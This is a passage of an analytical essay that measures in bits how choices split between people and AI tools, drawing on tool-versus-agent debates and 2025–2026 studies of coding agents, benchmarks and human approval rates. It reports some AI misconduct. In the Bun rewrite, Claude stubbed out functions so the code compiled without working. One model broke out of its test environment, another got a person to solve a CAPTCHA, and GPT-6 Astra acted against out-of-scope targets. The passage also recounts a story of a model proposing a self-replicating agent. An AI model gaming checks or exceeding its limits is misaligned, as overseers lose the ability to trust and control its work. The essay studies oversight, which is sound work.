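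The split also depends on how much the operator specifies. An operator who worked out and typed in every delay would supply all 23 bits, and the tool would select nothing. If the operator typed "any building, but neatly", the tool would supply the 20 bits for the delays and also select which building falls.

### Whether training made the choice

The delays might look like the work of whoever trained the tool. When Wentworth asked how much optimization an observed bit can unlock, Ben Amitay made the related point that a language model isn't a very good assistant by itself, but a fairly small amount of optimization is enough to turn it into one. In his view, the assistant "was already there, with very small but not negligible probability". He added that it isn't easy to describe mathematically how the optimization was already there.

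Some invented figures illustrate how much less optimization comes from steering a model than from its earlier training. Suppose a raw model would behave like a helpful assistant one time in a thousand. Making it always do so takes about 10 bits of optimization. For a reply of a hundred words from a vocabulary of 50,000, even if a trillion trillion different replies would be equally good, the chance that a random string of words is one of them is about one in 2¹⁴⁸⁰, or about 1,480 bits. The steering therefore accounts for about 10 bits, and the earlier training to predict text made the other 1,470 possible.

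Training is a structuring cause of each answer because it gave the model a way of going from questions to answers, but it doesn't follow that training chose the particular reply. The developers didn't know what anybody would ask, just as the maker of a thermostat doesn't know when the water will cool. The question determines which answer appears.

The tool may also use information that didn't exist during training. Suppose the right delays depend on the wind, which is equally likely to blow from any of four directions. A tool that always used the delays for a north wind would succeed one morning in four, which is 18 bits better than random delays. A tool trained to read the wind each morning and set the delays to match would succeed every time, and the reading would account for the other 2 bits.

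### Ends and means

The compromise view accepts that both the operator and the tool select:

1. People select ends. The operator decides that building 5 should come down.
2. Tools select means. The AI tool decides on the delays.
3. Choosing a means leaves the end as it was.
4. The roles are therefore separate, and the person still decides what happens.

A route planner fits this description well. The driver picks the destination, the software picks the roads, and most drivers don't mind which roads they take.

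But an instruction rarely settles every side effect that people care about. Suppose each working set of delays sends the dust either south over a car park or north over some allotments. The operator typed only 5, so the tool determines the direction, which is 1 bit of the outcome. The people with allotments may care more about this bit than about the operator's 3 bits.

More powerful tools could have much worse side effects. *Tools versus agents*, a forum post, describes a hypothetical AI that is asked to "prevent human suffering" and returns two plans, one to kill everyone and the other to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. Both plans fit the wording of the request. In another online discussion, a commenter imagines telling a superintelligent car to get to Albany as fast as possible, and the car sends other drivers emotionally manipulative emails to keep them at home.

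A user who notices such a gap can close it by adding to the instruction. An operator who types "5, with the dust to the south" supplies 4 bits instead of 3. But nobody can list every side effect in advance. A user can instead look at the plan before anyone carries it out, and much of the debate about "tool AI" concerns how much that helps.

### Looking at the plan first

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the Singularity Institute, a research group that Yudkowsky had helped to found, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces this part of his criticism. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best. A user who doesn't like the route can reject it or change the settings.

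In Karnofsky's scheme, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximize some parameter, given the available data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool summarizes the calculation for the user, including the action's likely intermediate effects and other actions that score well. A programmer who can keep the calculation separate from the execution can build either one. Karnofsky thought the tool version of an advanced AI would be "extraordinarily useful" and far safer. If the tool needed more data, it could propose ways to collect it, and people could stop reviewing some of these proposals once they had seen that the process worked.

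Yudkowsky replied that the calculation involves choices the user doesn't make. Google Maps can't check every route, so it might use a fast search method that guarantees only a route within a known factor of the best one. The route it returns then depends on the details of the method. He expected a more general AI's answers to depend likewise on both the goal it was given and which answers its search found easily. In the panel example, the operator might read and approve a plan that sends the dust north, when the AI proposed that plan only because its search reached it first.

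He also doubted that people could always understand what they were approving. The chess computer Deep Blue can recommend a pawn move, but the full explanation is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If an AI recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check for themselves that the protein will fold as predicted. And plenty of software acts without human approval, such as the programs that reallocate a computer's memory or adjust a car's fuel mixture.

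Yudkowsky wrote that he had tried to describe precisely what is gained when a person approves an AI's suggestion, and had made little progress. Counting bits gives part of the answer. An approval is a choice between yes and no, so it carries at most 1 bit. Somebody who approves 99 suggestions in 100 supplies about 0.08 bits per suggestion on average. If the tool shows sixteen plans, the person can supply up to 4 bits, but only if the plans differ in ways the person can see, and the tool has already chosen which sixteen to show.

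The average understates the value of a veto, because a single refusal can prevent a disaster. But a person has to recognize a bad plan to veto it, and a summary of the plan can make that harder. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* cites Stuart Armstrong's warning that a summary may leave out a downside that matters to people, or present the plan in the most attractive light.

### How people lose the choosing

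Gwern argues that even a tool that works as intended tends to take over the choices, because people slow it down. If a person takes up half the time needed for each trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can at most double the overall speed as long as the person stays involved. Users also usually want a result, such as arriving at their destination, more than advice on how to get it.

His history of "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs, shows the choice of moves shifting from people to programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players were leaving most of the play to programs and picking among the moves that several of them suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes decided more and more games, some as trivial as a misclick. People now mainly prepare the programs' openings. A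 player who chooses among thirty legal moves contributes about 4.9 bits of selection. One who chooses among three suggestions contributes at most 1.6 bits, and one who leaves the move to the program contributes none.

Drivers who follow directions from navigation software have also given up some choices. Gwern calls them "appendages" of the software. If thousands of drivers each take the route that is best for them individually, they can slow everyone down. No driver chose the resulting traffic pattern, and the software only chose routes one at a time.

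Gwern sees the same pressure in drone warfare. He reports that the US Air Force struggles to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and sees signs that the work is turning them into rubber stamps. Official definitions of autonomous weapons depend on who selects the target. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention, while a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The International Committee of the Red Cross likewise defines autonomous weapons as those that select and apply force to targets without human intervention.

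These definitions depend on who chooses the target, even when that is the smaller selection, because that choice determines who gets hit. The homing torpedo contributes 6 bits of selection by finding the ship, and the crew that fires it contributes only 3 by choosing the ship, but the torpedo is semi-autonomous because the crew made the choice. If the crew instead sends it into a harbour and its software picks the ship, the torpedo is autonomous.

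Some writers think the pressure towards agents leaves room for a division of labour. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objects to picturing advanced AI as a single rational agent, a concept that began as an idealized model of human decision makers. He proposes a range of AI services instead. Whoever orders a service sets its task, so the system as a whole needs no goal of its own.

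Barak, answering Gwern's essay, agrees that people will build AI agents and find them useful, but argues that tools and agents specialize. For example, 99.9% of the computing behind a stock-trading agent built on a language model might go into training the model to predict text, with only a thin layer on top that makes it an agent. A commenter replied that people can easily turn such a model into an agent, and that competition pushes them to do it. The share of computing also doesn't show which part holds the goal. The operator at the panel has the goal of bringing down building 5 but supplies almost none of the energy that does it.

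### When the best plan is an agent

In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, the pseudonymous writer Veedrac tells a story about a language model that a researcher has made as harmless as possible. The model has no wants, has no memory between questions, and can't think for longer than the equivalent of about ten seconds. When the researcher asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, the model suggests buying them online. When the researcher asks for a better way, it replies with a short program that asks the model for a list of ideas, asks it to write code for each one, and runs the code.

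Veedrac describes two endings. In one, the researcher reads the program and decides not to run it. In the other, the program runs, and it starts copies that start further copies, improve themselves and pursue paperclips without limit. The model suggested an agent because an agent is an effective way of getting paperclips and such a program was easy to write, not because it had a goal of becoming one.

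*Tools want to become agents* reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. Someone asks a tool for the plan that makes best use of their resources. The tool is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to run it as an agent. In both cases the person chose the end and the tool chose a means, as the compromise view says. But the means was another selector, which would make many choices that nobody had reviewed. Approving the program would be a 1-bit decision, however many selections it made afterwards.

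The story separates how well a system optimizes from whether it is an agent. One commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of the essay thought such claims were false on any reasonable definition of optimization and agency. The dispute matters less for deciding who selects, because a sieve selects stones without being an agent, and a language model can select a program in the same way.

### The debate since 2025

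In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), a post in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor attribute the choice of target to people and institutions. They see a long causal chain between an advance in AI and its effects on society. They think benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so people have many chances to shape the outcome. They also argue that human ability has no fixed biological limit because it comes from mastering tools, including AI, a view that resembles Barak's example of the driver and forklift.

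In World Bank conference slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan predicts that much of future human work will be specifying tasks and controlling AI. Both are kinds of selection, because a specification narrows the possible outcomes before the tool starts and control rules some out while it works. How much people select depends on how detailed their specifications are and how often they use the controls.

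In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens objects that gradual effects don't show that AI is continuous with earlier technology. Gradual adoption also doesn't determine whether the user or the tool chooses the target. It gives institutions time to react, but a tool that leaves its user little to decide will do so however many firms have it.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that developers can't get docile tools just by wanting them, because training AIs to be more effective also tends to make them act more like agents. For example, OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix some broken tests, and another OpenAI model thought of a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out programs. These cases support the objection about side effects more than the claim that the models had chosen their own ends. The models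 were working on tasks people had set, but they found means that most people wouldn't have expected the instructions to cover.

People can also let AI tools choose their goals. A contributor to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, an online discussion, asks whether chief executives might defer even high-level strategy to narrow AI tools far short of general intelligence. Suppose the head of the demolition firm asks a tool which building to bring down next and always passes its answer to the operator. If the tool's answer changes from building 5 to building 3, building 3 comes down, whatever the executive prefers. The executive still chooses the question, though, and asking which demolition would make the most money could lead to a different building from asking which one the neighbours would miss least.

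## How much people select when AI agents do the work

Several studies and company reports from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how people and AI systems divide the choices. Most come from companies that sell the systems, and some use the companies' own models to judge who decided what.

### A person picks the problem and a system finds the proof

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a benchmark made for the research organisation Epoch AI, tests AI systems on unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects the problems, went through the 652 open ones and chose 65 whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. These gave 68 conjectures. A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt at each, with a budget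 of $300 and 72 hours, and no human guidance.

A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 problems. Two older OpenAI models and two Claude models from Anthropic resolved none with the same budget.

Choosing one of the 68 conjectures takes log₂ 68, or about 6.1, bits of selection. Finding a proof takes far more. If the proof has 1,000 characters, each one of 100 possible symbols, picking out a single string takes about 6,640 bits. Even if 10³⁶ of the strings were valid proofs, finding one would still take about 6,500 bits. Nobody has counted the valid proofs, and real ones may be much longer, so these figures only indicate the scale.

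However, the person's 6 bits matter a great deal to the result, because Astra will almost certainly resolve conjecture 74 but not most of the others. Adamczewski and Bloom gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets. It resolved conjecture 74 in all six attempts and conjecture 126 in all four. It resolved two others in one attempt out of three, and a fifth in two out of four. For 56 of the remaining 63, it completed two to five attempts each and resolved none.

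In the test itself, the system tries every conjecture, so nobody picks which ones to work on. Astra's abilities determined which two of the 68 became theorems. There are 2,278 possible pairs, so this selection amounts to about 11 bits.

The problem also left the method of proof open. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought the six solutions to conjecture 74 contained three distinct arguments. The conjecture is about colouring the points of a network so that linked points have different colours. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a network can need infinitely many colours even if every finite part of it becomes two-colourable once a few links are removed, however slowly the permitted number of removals grows with the size of the part. Astra proved that if the number grows slowly enough, three colours are always enough. Neither Erdős nor Astra chose this answer, since the checker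 accepts only valid proofs.

The exact wording of a problem can change the answer. In an earlier project, another group's system proved one Erdős conjecture under one reading of the word "density" and disproved it under another. When a problem on his list allowed several readings, Bloom chose the one that best captured the problem's spirit.

Choosing 65 problems out of 652 is a selection of about 300 bits, much more than choosing one conjecture from the finished list. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their test measures the ability to solve problems, not the ability to find them, which is often the harder part of research. A system that proves an open conjecture has to find its own intermediate results, but it doesn't have to decide that the conjecture is worth proving.

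Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a web page that tracks the same problems, listed 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October 2026. Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. The page counts solutions found with or without AI, so its total doesn't measure what AI systems achieved without human guidance.

### Rewriting half a million lines of code

In the Erdős test, a short statement and a strict checker define success. Large software has no such statement, so the person in charge has to define a good result in other ways. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner did this for Bun, a tool he created for running JavaScript programs. Bun was 535,496 lines of code in the programming language Zig, and Sumner wanted it in Rust, which rules out several kinds of memory error that had been causing crashes.

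The job took 11 days, with one engineer supervising up to about 64 copies of Claude at a time. It would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year. This account is Sumner's, and he works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025.

| Choice | Who made it, by Sumner's account |
|---|---|
| Move to Rust, move to C++ or enforce stricter rules in Zig | Sumner |
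| Rewrite everything at once or in stages | Sumner |
| Keep the old structure or redesign it | Sumner |
| How each Zig pattern should look in Rust | Sumner and Claude, in about three hours of discussion |
| How long each piece of stored data stays valid | Claude, with other copies of Claude reviewing and Sumner reading the result |
| How to fix about 16,000 compiler errors | Claude, with other copies reviewing |
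| Whether to merge the finished code | Sumner |

Sumner calls the second and third choices the only big questions about how to do the rewrite, and everything after them "tactics". If each had two equally likely answers, together they would carry 2 bits. But Sumner also gave Claude the old program, which already settled almost everything the new one should do. If each line of the old program carried only 10 bits of choice, the whole program would carry more than five million. Claude was a little like the cable from the demolition panel, because much of its output came from choices somebody had made earlier. Claude's own selection was mainly finding Rust code that behaved the same way as the old program.

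Bun's test suite did much of the checking. It makes more than a million checks and is written in a third language, so it could test both the old and new versions. Like Ashby's sieve, it rejected any version that failed a check, without Sumner having to inspect each line.

Sumner's instructions still left gaps. When he asked for every part of the program to compile, Claude replaced some functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, so the code compiled but didn't do its job. Claude also began writing long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and a few hours later both habits had stopped. That one rule changed many later edits, an effect that would not show up in a count of the lines each side wrote.

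The new version passed the whole test suite on all six platforms before Sumner merged it, but it is known to have broken 19 things that had worked before. In one case, Claude had left a placeholder value of 64 where the old code calculated a larger number. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects reached the limit. Neither the instructions nor the tests ruled out the placeholder, so it set the limit until somebody noticed.

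The rewrite is a favourable case for human control because people had already built the program that Claude had to reproduce. It gives little idea of how people and Claude would divide the choices on a new program with no old version to copy and no tests.

### Planning and execution in ordinary work

Much more evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each transcript and sorted them into planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, and execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. It then attributed each decision to the user or to Claude.

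On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Claude took an average of about ten actions per instruction, such as reading a file or running a command. That average was about eight when people made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

This is close to the compromise view that people select ends and tools select means, but Claude made about 30% of the planning decisions, so the division is far from complete. The percentages also give every decision equal weight. When the demolition operator types 5 and the AI tool works out the delays, a classifier might record one decision each, although by the earlier calculation the operator's was worth 3 bits and the tool's 20. A count can also mislead if one of Claude's planning decisions settles something the user cares about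 more than everything else in the session.

The model also rated how much each user seemed to know about the task. In typical novice sessions, an instruction led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with about 12 actions and 3,200 words in expert sessions. So the users who got the most work from each instruction could also say most precisely what they wanted. An accountant who has never used Python but can list the exact rules a script must enforce counts as an expert. That list rules out many programs that a vaguer request would allow, so it carries more bits.

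Novice sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% of sessions by users rated intermediate or higher. Verified success required firm evidence in the transcript, such as passing tests. The comparison adjusted for the kind of work, its estimated value and several other differences. However, the model judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, and a user may look more expert in a session that happens to go well.

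Anthropic couldn't observe whether anyone later used the code. The study also left out non-interactive use, in which programs run the agent without a person in the session. Such use is a substantial share of all activity, and it's probably where people make the fewest decisions while the agent works.

### What an approval conveys

Many systems ask a person to approve each step. If somebody accepts 95 of every 100 proposals, an acceptance is no surprise and carries −log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.074 bits. A refusal carries −log₂ 0.05 ≈ 4.32 bits. The average is

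0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32 ≈ 0.29 bits per proposal.

The answers can convey at most this much about anything, including what the person wants. Someone who refuses five proposals in 100 at random also produces 0.29 bits of surprise, but their answers convey nothing about which proposals are good.

Published rates for Claude Code allow the same calculation. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude's requests to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work.

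| What the person reviews | Share approved | Most that each answer can convey on average (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Single actions in Claude Code | 97% | 0.19 |
| Proposals in the example above | 95% | 0.29 |
| Plans in Claude Code | 61% | 0.96 |

A person's answer about a plan can give an agent about five times as much information as an answer about a single action. A plan also shapes many later actions, and someone who rejects it can explain what to change, which gives the agent far more information than a yes or no.

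A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because most of the actions may be harmless. Anthropic tested this by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 910 (about 86%) approved it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Anthropic also published the figures to support replacing these requests with an automatic check. Even so, the study suggests that many approvals convey much less than the upper limit.

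A rare veto can still be worth more than all the other answers together. Suppose the demolition firm's tool proposes 1,000 plans, one of which would drop a building onto an occupied school. A reviewer who refuses only that plan prevents the accident while conveying about 0.011 bits per proposal, or 11 bits in total. Refusing 50 harmless plans and approving the dangerous one would convey up to 0.29 bits per proposal, about 25 times as much, without preventing the accident.

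Reviewers can also let the system run and interrupt it when something looks wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study, from February 2026. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with roughly 750 sessions. Over the same range of experience, interruptions rose from about 5% of steps to about 9%. By the formula above, this raises the most each step can convey from 0.29 bits to 0.44. Experienced users may therefore be giving up routine approvals without giving up control, although the figures don't show whether they interrupt at the moments that matter.

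### Who leads the research

AI companies also use their own systems to develop the next ones, so whoever chooses the research affects more than one project. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The company based these figures on ratings by its own models.

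We can't tell from this figure alone who chose the targets. A person might choose a question and leave Claude to plan and run every experiment, or Claude might propose the question too. Both could count as work led by Claude, but Claude would have chosen what the company learns about only in the second case. The percentage also doesn't measure how important the work is, even though one decision about which model to train can determine the purpose of thousands of hours of later work.

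*Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, The Decoder's summary of a June 2026 essay, reports that Anthropic sees itself on a path where AI makes companies much more productive while people keep control of the direction. Human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. A company that wants to move faster can do so by reviewing less, so the pressure Gwern described for trading and chess applies here too.

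In *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI similarly claims that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. It also announces that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By mid-August, its agents were working the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a member of the research organisation worked.

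In one of OpenAI's two kinds of measurement, high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text that its coding agents produce. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because choosing a direction takes very little text. "Work on the second idea" is five words and could decide what a team does for a year, while the code that follows might run to thousands of lines.

The other measurement is how often people step in. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. So people were still steering many of the longer tasks after the initial instruction. But the figure counts a researcher who changed the aim of a task the same as one who fixed a broken file path. It also leaves out tasks with an uncertain outcome and covers only work inside OpenAI.

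Both companies are reporting on themselves, and they have reasons to show rapid progress and to reassure people that humans remain in charge. To estimate how much of the selection took place before any agent started work, an outside researcher would need a record of which projects each company considered, who proposed them and who turned them down.

### Whether a system pursues the goal it was given

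Even if a person sets the goal, the system may not use its full ability to reach it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks that involve gathering information, reasoning and carrying out a plan. The researchers used smaller subtasks to estimate each model's abilities, then measured how fully it used them when pursuing the whole goal. Their measure compares behaviour with ability, unlike the maximum entropy measure discussed earlier, which scores how well a goal predicts behaviour.

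Most of the models were not fully goal-directed. Their goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks and was distinct from performance. Motivational prompts made only a moderate difference.

A tool can have an ability without being goal-directed enough to use it. Suppose the demolition firm's tool can read the wind and calculate the delays to match when asked to do each separately, but when the operator types 5, it skips the reading and assumes a north wind. It then succeeds only one morning in four, although it has the ability to succeed every time. How much of the target gets through therefore depends on whether the tool uses its abilities.

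A model may fall short in this way because it stopped too early, or because it failed to recognize that a skill it had shown on a subtask was useful for the larger task, so the shortfall doesn't show that it has some other goal. The models Everitt and colleagues tested are also more than a year old, and newer ones may use their abilities more fully.

A system can also pursue a goal by doing things it was not allowed to do. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra acted against out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In those runs, the limits people had set did not determine which targets the system acted against. The percentages don't show whether Astra was still working towards its assigned goal at the time. If the demolition tool brought down building 6 to make room for building 5 to fall, it would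 still be serving the operator's choice, but it would also have added a target the operator never chose.
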